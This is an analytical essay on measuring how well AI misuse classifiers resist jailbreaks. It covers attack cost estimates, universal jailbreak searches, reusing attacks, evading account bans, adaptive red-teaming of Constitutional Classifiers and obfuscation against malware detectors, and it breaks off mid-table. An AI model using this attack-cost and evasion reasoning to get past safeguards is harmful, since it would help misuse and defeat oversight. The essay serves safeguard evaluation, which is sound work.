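Cunningham and colleagues measured how much Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell under two attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% with the first attack and 49% with the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

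Cunningham and colleagues warn against relying on this loss as a second line of defence, because it varied so much between the two attacks that attackers can probably find others that cause a smaller loss. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), which gave the effect its name, found losses of up to 91% but no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it harmed the answers. It also found that more capable models lost just as much.

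That last finding has not held up for newer models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths. The weakest, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. One reason is that stronger models can decode disguised text that weaker ones can't read. Performance still fell more on tasks that need long reasoning than on recall of facts, and in a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on the loss in their safety cases, the documented arguments that a system is safe enough.

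An answer can be partly useful, whereas malware either runs or doesn't, so the tester has to choose a cut-off for how useful an answer must be to count as harmful. In their red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it contains at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. Requiring more detail would make the same classifier look stronger. Reporting the curve at two or three cut-offs would be better, especially since half the detail may be enough for an attacker who already knows the rest.

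### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues turn their results into dollars by imagining an attacker on a budget. The attacker picks a combination of techniques at random and tries it on eight harmful requests. If it fails on more than half, the attacker moves on. If it passes, the attacker tries it on about 100 requests to make sure that it works reliably, and stops at the first one that does. The estimated cost is:

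cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

If 10% of candidates pass the quick check, the average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts instead of 103, which saves a lot of money. The last term raises the cost when the successful candidates are minor variants of one trick, because the attacker then has fewer separate chances of finding something that works.

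A universal jailbreak in one of the five domains cost, on average, about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the cost for each domain.

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with quick check | 102 | over 14,200 | 136 | 164 | 206 |
| Grok 4.5, without | 719 | over 14,200 | 838 | 925 | 954 |
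| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with quick check | 307 | over 14,200 | 393 | 316 | 581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without | 3,300 | over 14,200 | 2,800 | 1,900 | 6,200 |

The attacker's strategy changes the price by a factor of between about 5 and 11. It also changes which domain is cheapest to break on Gemini, from chemical weapons with the quick check to explosives without it. Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini either way, and the order of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their other assumptions. The dollar figures are much less stable. The estimate even falls when they require a jailbreak to work on a larger share of requests, partly because confirming that it works then takes fewer trials.

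Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain, and put the cost of finding one at over $14,200. This lower bound comes from a standard rule for tests with no successes. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 work. They report the same bound wherever they found no jailbreak, regardless of the model or whether the attacker uses the quick check, so it can't be used to rank the models. A larger test with no successes would raise the bound even if the safeguards stayed the same.

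These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which contains 67 techniques and automatic graders. They include the model owner's charges for queries but not the cost of building the toolkit or replacing banned accounts, so an attacker starting from nothing would pay more. But the graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, which makes the models look somewhat safer than they are. The test also excludes attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues expect to be more effective against the strongest safeguards. The $14,200 bound therefore applies to random search among known techniques, and a skilled attacker with a better method might pay less.

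The leaderboard also doesn't give an FPR for each system, which the Android malware contest required. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in mid-July 2026, before the August update, so it was presumably still blocking most biology questions. That doesn't make the result wrong, but a buyer would want to know how many harmless requests a model refuses in order to make attacks costly.

A different measure avoids dollars. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to consider where a conversation is heading before it replies, and then calculated:

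cost per success = average effort per harmful request / share of requests that succeed

They divide the defended model's cost per success by the undefended model's. Their defence multiplied this cost by 3.1 to 122, depending on the attack. It did not make the model refuse more harmless requests on sensitive topics. The model fully answered 93.3% of them with the defence, compared with 93.0% without it.

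The ratio of 122 is imprecise because the attack rarely succeeded against the defended model. It succeeded on 104 of 120 requests (86.7%) against the undefended model and on 2 of 120 (1.7%) against the defended one. One more success against the defended model would have lowered the ratio to about 80, and one fewer would have raised it to about 240. Effort is also measured in different units (turns of conversation, separate attempts or rounds of search, for example) for different attacks, so a ratio of 6 for one attack isn't necessarily twice as good as a ratio of 3 for another.

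The formula adds the effort used on failed requests to the effort used on successful ones. This suits an attacker who would accept an answer to any of the 120 requests, but someone who needs one particular answer might get it on the first try or never. Each attack also stops after a fixed number of tries, so the ratio doesn't measure how much effort a more persistent attacker would need.

### Repeated attempts and banned accounts

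A high detection rate per attempt can still give poor protection against somebody who keeps trying. If the classifier catches a share d of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − dⁿ

If a classifier detects 99.9% of attacks, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after about 693 attempts, which a program sending one request a minute would make in under 12 hours.

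If a company bans accounts for misuse, an attacker may need many of them. Suppose a weaker classifier catches 99% of attempts, and the company bans an account after three flags. The attacker now needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. Nearly every attempt is flagged, so each account lasts for about three attempts, and the attacker needs about 23 accounts. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how hard it is to open an account. An attacker could open 23 in an afternoon if each took only a new email address, but if each required a verified identity and a payment card, most people would have to buy stolen accounts.

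The company could ban after a single flag and force the attacker to use 69 accounts, but it would also ban more harmless users. Waiting for three flags would cut the attacker's costs by two-thirds, but it would also lower the chance of a ban from 39% to about 1.4% for the harmless user in the earlier example, who sends 1,000 messages at an FPR of 0.05%. The benefit would be smaller for chemists and others whose work resembles misuse, because their false alarms come in clusters.

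Bans are more effective if the attacker needs many answers. Fifty successes at 99% detection would take about 5,000 attempts on average, and roughly 1,650 accounts. A company would have a good chance of noticing that many accounts, for instance because they share payment details or send similar requests.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones often aren't. Sending the same message 1,000 times to a classifier that always gives it the same score amounts to one attempt. Some requests are also harder to get through than others. If every call in He and colleagues' comparison had the same independent chance of success, the results after five calls imply that both attacks would succeed on practically every request within 100 calls. But one attack failed on 8 of the 200 requests, and the other failed on 17. Over short runs, independence can be a fair approximation. One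 attack on Miah and colleagues' defended model succeeded on 11.7% of requests within three attempts, which would imply 34% within ten. The actual figure was 38.3%.

The more dangerous failure of independence is that an attack can be reused. Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, the next request no longer faces 99% detection. The cost of each answer becomes:

cost per answer = search cost / number of answers + cost of running the attack once more

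If a universal jailbreak on chemical weapons costs $102 to find, an attacker who wants 100 answers pays about a dollar per answer for the search, plus the price of the queries. Even a $14,200 search comes to $14.20 per answer if the attacker, or a group sharing the method, gets 1,000 answers from it. In the example with bans, the attacker might lose 23 accounts finding the method and then need only a few more for the other 49 answers, instead of more than 1,600.

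A budget for a single request overstates the protection against an attacker with many questions, who can reuse one successful attack. Testers should report the cost of finding a reusable attack separately from the cost of using it. The developer can influence both. For example, if the developer blocks the attack after 20 answers instead of 1,000, the search costs the attacker 50 times as much per answer.

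### Why one limit goes out of date

It is hard to name a budget that attackers won't exceed. A company can cap the queries from each account, but it has less control over the number of accounts and none over what attackers do on other systems. They can practise on open models before they query a commercial one, much as the Gmail researchers practised on substitute models.

Automation makes the problem worse. The FAR.AI red-teamer's choices raised the success rate against Grok 4.5 from 6.3% of combinations to 77%. Few people have that expertise today, but if an AI agent can learn to choose as well, anyone who can pay for the agent will have it. A limit in expert hours would then be a poor guide to how many people could mount the attack. A limit in dollars has the same weakness, because the cost of a query tends to fall as computing gets cheaper. A limit in accounts may stay useful longer if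 companies check identities, though attackers can also buy stolen accounts.

A developer can partly address this by publishing the attacker's chance of success across a range of query budgets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within 100 queries, 15% within 1,000 and 60% within 10,000. If $1,000 buys 1,000 queries this year and 10,000 next year, readers can see without a new test that a $1,000 attacker's chance of success has risen from 15% to 60%. They couldn't work this out if the developer had published only the 15% figure.

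The curve also goes out of date when someone invents a better attack, and nobody can safely extrapolate it past its last point. The performance of Doan and colleagues' detectors fell little at small budgets and then steeply at larger ones. Testers should therefore measure the curve well beyond the budgets they think attackers have today.

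## Testing against attackers who adapt

Replaying old attacks is the simplest way to test a detector, but it usually overstates how well the detector protects, because an attacker whose first technique fails will try another.

Suppose a misuse classifier stops 95 of 100 known techniques. A test that replays all 100 gives a detection rate of 95%, which is an average over the techniques. But an attacker needs only one that works. If they try the techniques in random order, they will find one of the five that work after about 17 attempts, on average, and can then use it for every later request.

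Developers also train classifiers on the attacks they know about. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That result is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but weak evidence that the classifier would block a variation that somebody devises after studying the fix.

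Testing on live traffic has the same difficulty if another classifier supplies the labels. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after replying. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures would not count a conversation that fooled both as a miss. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, so gaps in existing detectors are a real concern.

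Adaptive attacks have broken many published AI defences. Two of those in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95% of attacks optimised against them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that doing 10% better on a fixed benchmark typically doesn't make a detector measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

### How to run an adaptive test

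An adaptive test has five steps:

1. Freeze the detector, its threshold and the system around it, and measure the FPR of that exact version.
2. State what the attacker knows and can do, and what will count as success.
3. Let the attacker optimise against this particular detector, up to the largest budget in the test.
4. Check that the attacks that got through still achieve their aim.
5. Report the detection rate at every budget, together with the FPR.

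Without the freeze, nobody can tell which version of a system a result describes. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version, and the final one might be much harder to break or hardly any harder.

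Measuring the FPR on the same version that was red-teamed stops a developer from red-teaming a strict classifier and then releasing a lenient one. A developer could do this without intending to mislead anyone. For example, any red-teaming of Fable 5's biology safeguards before Anthropic relaxed them in August 2026 tested a stricter system than the one biologists used afterwards.

The frozen version should include the software that connects the classifier to the model. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that bugs in this software can act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

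It is better to keep the classifier frozen during a test. If the developer changes it halfway through, the attackers will have spent part of their budget on one system and part on another, and the results won't give a curve for either. A real company would patch weaknesses while under attack, and one that patches quickly deserves credit for that, but the speed of patching is better measured separately.

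Testers and developers should agree before a test on what counts as success, because they may well disagree afterwards. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026 after learning of the Amazon researchers' technique, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow, that it had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that thousands of hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic and the government were judging the safeguards by different criteria, and the test results couldn't settle which was right.

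What counts as a bypass can also change later. Anthropic now lets users of Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them. Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained would probably not count as a bypass under the new policy, so a tester who compared the two models by counting bypasses would be comparing policies as well as classifiers.

Anthropic has drafted a scale that grades cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. These grades are more informative than pass or fail, but they depend on the date as well as on the safeguards. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021.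 The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer who published only the grades could appear to have improved a classifier that hadn't changed, so testers should also publish how many forbidden requests each attack got the model to answer.

### Malware defences under stronger attacks

Malware researchers have learned that a defence can look strong until somebody attacks it properly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) re-tested seven defences for Android malware detectors, along with an undefended neural network. The detectors represent each app as a list of 10,000 yes-or-no features. The attacker has a full copy of the detector and tries to evade it by changing as few features as possible.

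The table gives each detector's FPR on unaltered apps and the share of malicious apps that evaded it, in percent.

| Detector | FPR | Evaded with up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 3.1 | 94.8 | 100 | 100 |
| KDE | 5.5 | 93.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DLA | 4.3 | 91.2 | 100 | 100 |
| DNN+ | 6.2 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ICNN | 10.6 | 94.8 | 100 | 100 |
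| AT-rFGSM | 6.5 | 51.4 | 92.0 | 99.5 |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.6 | 23.3 | 65.2 | 96.6 |
| PAD-SMA | 10.4 | 36.3 | 89.8 | 94.6 |

KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN add a check to the network that is meant to recognise altered malware. The checks caused more false alarms and did almost nothing to stop the attack, which typically needed only four changes. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA instead train the network on altered malware, which helped a lot at small attack budgets. PAD-SMA combines both approaches.

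In earlier tests by its developers, PAD-SMA caught over 83% of the malware altered by 15 attacks, with no limit on the number of changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attack, also unlimited, lowered the detection rate to about 5%. Since the budgets were the same, the difference came from the quality of the attack.

They also ran six older attacks against PAD-SMA, again with no limit, and between 37% and 80% of the malware evaded detection. A tester who had only the weakest of the six would have put PAD-SMA's detection rate at 63%. The choice of attack could also reverse the ranking of two defences. One older attack evaded AT-MaxMA 33% of the time and PAD-SMA 69%, while another evaded AT-MaxMA 92% of the time and PAD-SMA 80%. A careful tester would therefore run several attacks and count a malicious app as missed if any of them got it past the detector.

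The attacker's knowledge made an even larger difference. When the attacker didn't know about PAD-SMA's additional check and optimised only against the main network, 3.3% of the malware got through, compared with 94.6% when the attacker knew about it. An AI developer might likewise get excellent results from a second classifier that red-teamers don't know about, but those results would hold only until attackers found out about it.

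The best defence also depends on the attacker's budget. AT-MaxMA was clearly better than PAD-SMA when attackers could make 10 or 50 changes, and slightly worse when they had no limit. AT-MaxMA is therefore the better choice if attackers are expected to make only a few changes, but a test with only an unlimited budget would have favoured PAD-SMA.

These results are more useful for showing how badly earlier tests could mislead than for choosing a product. The FPRs range from 3% to nearly 11%, far above what production detectors allow. The defences that resisted attacks best also raised more false alarms than most of the others. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered lists of features, not working apps.

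*One Detector Fits All* comes closer to the full procedure, because its attacker rewrites real code and the researchers compare detectors at a fixed FPR of 1%. The study tested detectors of malicious Python packages, bundles of code that programmers download and reuse. An automatic tool obfuscated, or disguised, the code of known malicious packages and optimised the disguise against each detector's score. The researchers used unit tests and checks on some real malicious packages to confirm that the disguised code still behaved the same way.

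The best detector caught 95.3% of the original packages but only 24.3% of the disguised ones. A second detector's rate fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The tests on original and disguised packages used the same harmless packages, so a change of threshold can't explain the drop. However, each round of testing had only about 670 harmless packages, so an FPR of 1% rested on about seven false alarms.

The researchers then trained the best detector on disguised packages and ran the optimisation again from scratch against the new version. The retrained detector caught 86.8% of the resulting packages. Running the optimisation again was essential because the packages from the first attack had been optimised against the old detector, so a fixed test that reused them would have overstated the new detector's protection. But the attacker had only the kinds of disguise that the detector had trained on, and a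 new kind might evade it more often.

The improvement was much smaller on real packages. Over 80 days of new uploads to PyPI, at an FPR of about 1%, the retrained detector caught 246 of 354 malicious packages and the original caught 242. Only about a quarter of the malicious packages that the two detectors found used any of the disguises. An adaptive test measures what attackers could do, and many of them don't yet need disguises. The researchers got their best results by training on a fifth of the disguised packages. When they trained on all of them, detection on PyPI fell to 41%, a loss that a developer who measured only robustness could easily miss.

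Adaptive tests can confirm progress as well as expose failures. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) studied detectors that read a program's bytes directly. At best, training on altered malware cut the success rate of one leading attack from 90% to 5%. In most cases, training on a low-effort version of an attack made the detector more robust to the full version, and training on some attacks also helped against others. Data augmentation, a less demanding approach that adds altered examples without aiming them at the detector's weaknesses, did not stop the leading attacks. The researchers would have had trouble telling the two approaches apart without attacks strong enough to succeed 90% of the time.

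### Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers++

The closest AI counterpart is Constitutional Classifiers++, in which Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They describe each system's design, set thresholds using harmless conversations and then pay people to try to break each system.

The last-generation system uses one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's reply. Attackers could get past it by making each look harmless on its own. The exchange classifier reads the reply together with the message, and checks it repeatedly while the model is writing. This makes it harder for attackers to find a disguise that works, but takes 50% more computation. To reduce computation, the two-stage cascade screens everything with a small classifier and sends only what it flags to a larger one. The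 production system replaces the small classifier with a probe of the protected model, and judges suspicious exchanges by a weighted average of the probe's score and a larger classifier's. It needs about 3.5% as much computation as the last-generation system.

The 0.1% limit on WildChat refusals applied to the first two systems and to the cascade's second stage. For the production system, Cunningham and colleagues report only the refusal rate on live traffic.

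Cunningham and colleagues made many of their design choices using a fixed set of attacks. It contained about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by people whose work they had never used to train a classifier. The best probe let through about 1.4% of these attacks. A fixed set lets a developer compare dozens of variants in a day without hiring anybody. But they warn that relying only on such tests can produce a classifier overfitted to them, and they used human attackers to evaluate the finished systems.

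The red-teamers had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Language models wrote a checklist for each question and graded the answers against it. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on more than five of the eight questions.

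| System | Model protected | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Attacks that passed on all eight | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

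Red-teamers estimated that the four attacks that passed on all eight questions against the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours each. The one such attack against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

This unusually thorough evaluation includes human attackers who adapt, a check on whether the answers they obtained were useful, several measures of effort, and a refusal rate from real users. The results suggest that the three newer systems are harder to break than the last generation, but the counts for those three are too small to rank them with any confidence.

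The tests also differed in ways that affect the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the choice of protected model matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. More changed in the tests of the last two systems. Red-teamers no longer needed credits to send queries, and they received sample questions with the grading checklists. Four of the eight target questions were new. The maximum reward rose to $35,000, with more money for attacks that worked on every question and less for attacks that worked on only some.

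Some of these changes probably made the newer systems look better and others worse. When queries use no credits, people may send more of them for the same amount of thought, which raises the number of queries per vulnerability even if the classifier is no stronger. Sample checklists and larger rewards should help attackers succeed. The published figures don't show which effect was larger. Rerunning the old system under the new rules would have settled this, but it would have been expensive.

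The production system also refused about 40% more live traffic than the cascade did, so some of its apparent robustness may come from being stricter. In the paper, the 0.05% covers all refused queries, including any that were harmful, although Anthropic's summary describes it as refusals of harmless queries. The true FPR on that traffic is therefore probably somewhat lower.

### When attackers have a larger budget

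Cunningham and colleagues report that no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the production system, meaning an attack that passed on all eight questions. The only high-risk vulnerability was an attack that passed on at least six. Earlier in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain, and FAR.AI's leaderboard requires 75%, which is six out of eight. The attack would be universal by either of those definitions, leaving aside differences in how the two projects grade answers.

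Even with the strictest definition, the finding applies only to the attackers who took part and the effort they made. The cascade's bounty also produced no attack that passed on all eight questions, despite 569,000 queries. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper doesn't say whether those experts also tried the production system, whose bounty drew about a third as many queries.

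The result for the exchange classifier also depended on how long attackers kept trying. The only universal jailbreak found took one person 100 hours. If that person had stopped after 90, Cunningham and colleagues would have reported that nobody found one.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports an automated attack that used more queries than most of these bounties. It found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and for the classifier that screens messages to OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's system, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. UK AISI doesn't say which generation of Anthropic's classifiers it attacked, so this isn't evidence that the production system failed. But the attack on Anthropic's classifiers used more than three times as many queries as the production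 system's bounty, so that bounty can't show whether the system would withstand an attack on that scale.

The attack was harder than the prices suggest. UK AISI needed months to develop it, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with less time and fewer queries, and this result doesn't show that such attackers can now get through. Releasing working software could make the attack much easier for others, though, so UK AISI has withheld some details.

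UK AISI also ran the attack on OpenAI's system from accounts that were exempt from bans. If the classifier had flagged half of the 800,000 queries and OpenAI had banned each account after three flags, the attacker would have needed about 133,000 accounts. The exemption made sense for testing how the classifier performs when nothing else stops the attacker, but the result greatly understates how hard the attack would be for a criminal with ordinary accounts. UK AISI recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a classifier that judges each one separately is hard to defend against this kind of attack. A full evaluation would test the classifier with bans switched off and the whole system with bans in force.

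In its statement on Fable 5, Anthropic says that somebody will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It says it aims to shut down successful attacks quickly and to make the jailbreaks very expensive to produce. An evaluation of that strategy has to estimate the expense, and a report that nobody has succeeded so far gives at best a lower bound on it.

Total hours are a poor guide to that bound because they combine many people's work. If 50 people had shared the 1,736 hours equally, each would have worked for about 35 hours, and we would learn little about what one person could do in 350 hours. Anthropic already asks red-teamers how long each attack took to develop. If it also recorded the hours of those who gave up, it could estimate the chance that a red-teamer succeeds within 10, 30 or 100 hours, and publish those estimates alongside the refusal rate.

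## Comparing two classifiers

Readers usually can't tell from published results which of two misuse classifiers is better, because the developers report different measures or the same measure at different thresholds.

### What developers publish now

Papers on guard models, which are classifiers that anyone can download and put around an AI system, usually lead with the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it is high only when both are. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models this way in *TRACE: An Evidence-Grounded Benchmark for Safety Evaluation of Large Reasoning Models* (unrelated to Miah and colleagues' defence of the same name). On users' prompts, F1 ranged from 39.9% to 91.2%. PolyGuard-8B, which scored highest, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones.

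F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. In this benchmark, 57% of the prompts are unsafe. If one prompt in 1,000 were unsafe, PolyGuard-8B's error rates would give a precision of about 1% and an F1 of about 2%. The high base rate also inflates the F1 of guards that flag too much. A guard that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of roughly 70%, which is higher than the F1 of at least five of the 18 models.

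Wu and colleagues also plot both error rates, which reveal differences between classifiers that F1 doesn't capture. The ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 produce far more false alarms than missed unsafe items, while WildGuard and NemotronGuard do the reverse. An operator could reasonably prefer either kind of classifier.

Accuracy is an even worse metric, because a classifier that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate when one item in 1,000 is harmful. *Gate AI* (2026), a paper about a commercial product, more sensibly picks the threshold with the best F1 among those with an FPR of at most 1%, then applies that threshold to every dataset. It justifies the 1% limit with operators' reports that users ignore or bypass the detector when its FPR is above roughly that rate.

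Developers of closed systems tend to publish refusal rates and red-teaming results, while outside testers publish attack success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the grading is valid. The paper's analogy is a medical study that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. A similar mismatch occurs when one tester counts single attempts and another counts the best of several. An attack that works one time in ten has a success rate of 10% by the first method and, over ten independent attempts, 65% by the second.

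### Rankings that change with the false-positive rate

Comparing two detection rates can give a misleading ranking even when both measure the same thing on the same data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on seven kinds of failure that were absent from the monitors' training data. These include jailbreaks and misbehaviour by the AI system itself, such as lying about a failed software call. Some of the monitors combine a guard model with a measure of how unusual a conversation is, such as perplexity or Mahalanobis distance (how far a model's internal signals lie from those for ordinary safe conversations).

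The table gives the average detection rate over the seven kinds of failure, in percent.

| FPR | Guard alone | Guard with perplexity | Guard with Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7 | 36.0 | 34.9 |
| 1% | 38.8 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| 2% | 44.1 | 48.2 | 56.3 |

At a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.5%, adding perplexity to the guard works better than adding the Mahalanobis distance. The two tie at 1%, and the Mahalanobis distance is well ahead at 2%. The guard alone is the worst of the three monitors at every FPR, but it catches more at 1% than either combination does at 0.5%. If its developer published the 1% figure and the others published their 0.5% figures, the guard alone would appear to be the best.

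The lead at 0.5% may be due to chance. Feng and colleagues set the thresholds on the test set's own 2,160 safe conversations, so an FPR of 0.5% corresponds to about 11 conversations. Their main results also give 44.8% for the Mahalanobis combination at 1% FPR, while their comparison by FPR gives 43.1%. The eight-point lead at 2% is less likely to be due to chance because it is based on about 43 conversations.

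Two classifiers with the same FPR on one kind of traffic can have very different FPRs on another. Feng and colleagues ran the monitors, at their 1% thresholds, on 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, the perplexity combination flagged 10.9%, and the Mahalanobis combination flagged 98.4%. If 1% of harmless users wrote in Swahili, the overall FPR would be about 1.1% for the perplexity combination and 2.0% for the Mahalanobis one, so treating both as 1% would be unfair to the perplexity combination. Once someone noticed the problem, adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the training data was enough to cut the Mahalanobis combination's FPR on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average detection didn't change.

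### A protocol

A fair comparison of two classifiers would go roughly as follows.

1. Collect harmless conversations that neither developer has seen, with enough from specialists and from speakers of different languages to report their rates separately.
2. Set both thresholds on one part of this traffic, then confirm on the rest that the realised FPRs match.
3. Give attackers the same knowledge, tools and budget against each system, and assign them to systems at random.
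4. Have the same graders judge all the answers without knowing which system produced them.
5. Report detection for each family of attack at each budget, as well as the average.
6. Publish the counts behind every rate, with an interval for each rate and for the difference between the systems.

For the second step, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) offers a convenient measure, the realised FPR divided by the target. A ratio of 1 is on target. If both developers aimed for 0.1%, but one classifier has a ratio of 0.6 and the other 1.8, the second raises three times as many false alarms.

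Some safeguards, such as a model trained to refuse, have a single operating point and no threshold to adjust. The tester can measure such a safeguard's FPR and then set the adjustable classifier to match. *BioFirewall* does this to compare its own screening classifier with language models. Under one method of scoring its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 had an FPR of 1.5% and caught 28.1% of the hazards, while the classifier caught 92.1% at the same FPR.

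That gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the classifier's detection rate is sensitive to a few false alarms because there were only 362 harmless records. It caught 22.9% of the hazards with no false alarms, 72.0% with about four (an FPR of 1%), and 92.1% with five. A single harmless record could therefore determine whether it beats a competitor that catches 80%.

Publishing the counts also guards against calculation errors. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* recalculated the published error rates of 21 guardrail classifiers from their stored scores. The original software had interpolated linearly between points on the ROC curve when it should have counted the items above the threshold. Direct counting changed the FPR of 19 of the 21. In the worst case, a classifier with a published FPR of 50.0% had flagged only 23 of 1,500 harmless items (1.5%), so anyone choosing from the published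 figures would have rejected a usable detector.

Equal effort by attackers is the hardest condition to meet. Timm and colleagues ran one pool of attacks against every model, which is fair as long as nobody tailored the pool to one of those models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a benchmark from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons. They discovered after testing that one of their eleven attacks had used a Qwen model, one of the models under test, to write its prompts. They had also used that model to choose the attacks' settings. They calculate that dropping the one attack would not change the model's grade, but the choice of settings may have made it look weaker than the other models.

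A shared pool also can't measure resistance to attackers who adapt, because they would end up with different attacks on each system. The tester can instead give these attackers the same budget against each system.

### Curves that cross

If one classifier has the higher detection rate at every budget, any reasonable summary will favour it. But the curves of detection rate against budget often cross. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compared four image classifiers trained in different ways to resist small alterations. AT had the lowest error rate at the smallest of three budgets (38%) and the highest at the largest (92%). KW had the third-lowest error rate at the smallest budget (43%) and the lowest at the largest (73%). All three budgets were within the range researchers normally use.

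Risse and colleagues also prove that testing at a few budgets can't establish which classifier is better at the others. For any two separate sets of budgets, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget in the first set and the other is better at every budget in the second. A tester who found the same winner at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries would still have no guarantee that it wins at 3,000. Real curves are probably less erratic than constructed ones, but checking takes little extra work, since a tester who has run an attack up to 10,000 queries can usually plot the results for every smaller budget.

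Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing single-budget figures with whole curves. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on robustness from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 still reported a single budget. Reporting a single budget also gives developers a target. Two of the curves that Risse and colleagues drew bend at about the budget used in training, possibly because training pushed the errors just past that point.

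People will still want one number, but their choice of number can change which classifier looks better. In an invented example, classifier A still stops 99% of attackers after 100 queries, 97% after 1,000, 80% after 10,000 and 20% after 100,000. Classifier B stops 90%, 85%, 75% and 50% at the same query counts.

| Summary | A | B | Better |
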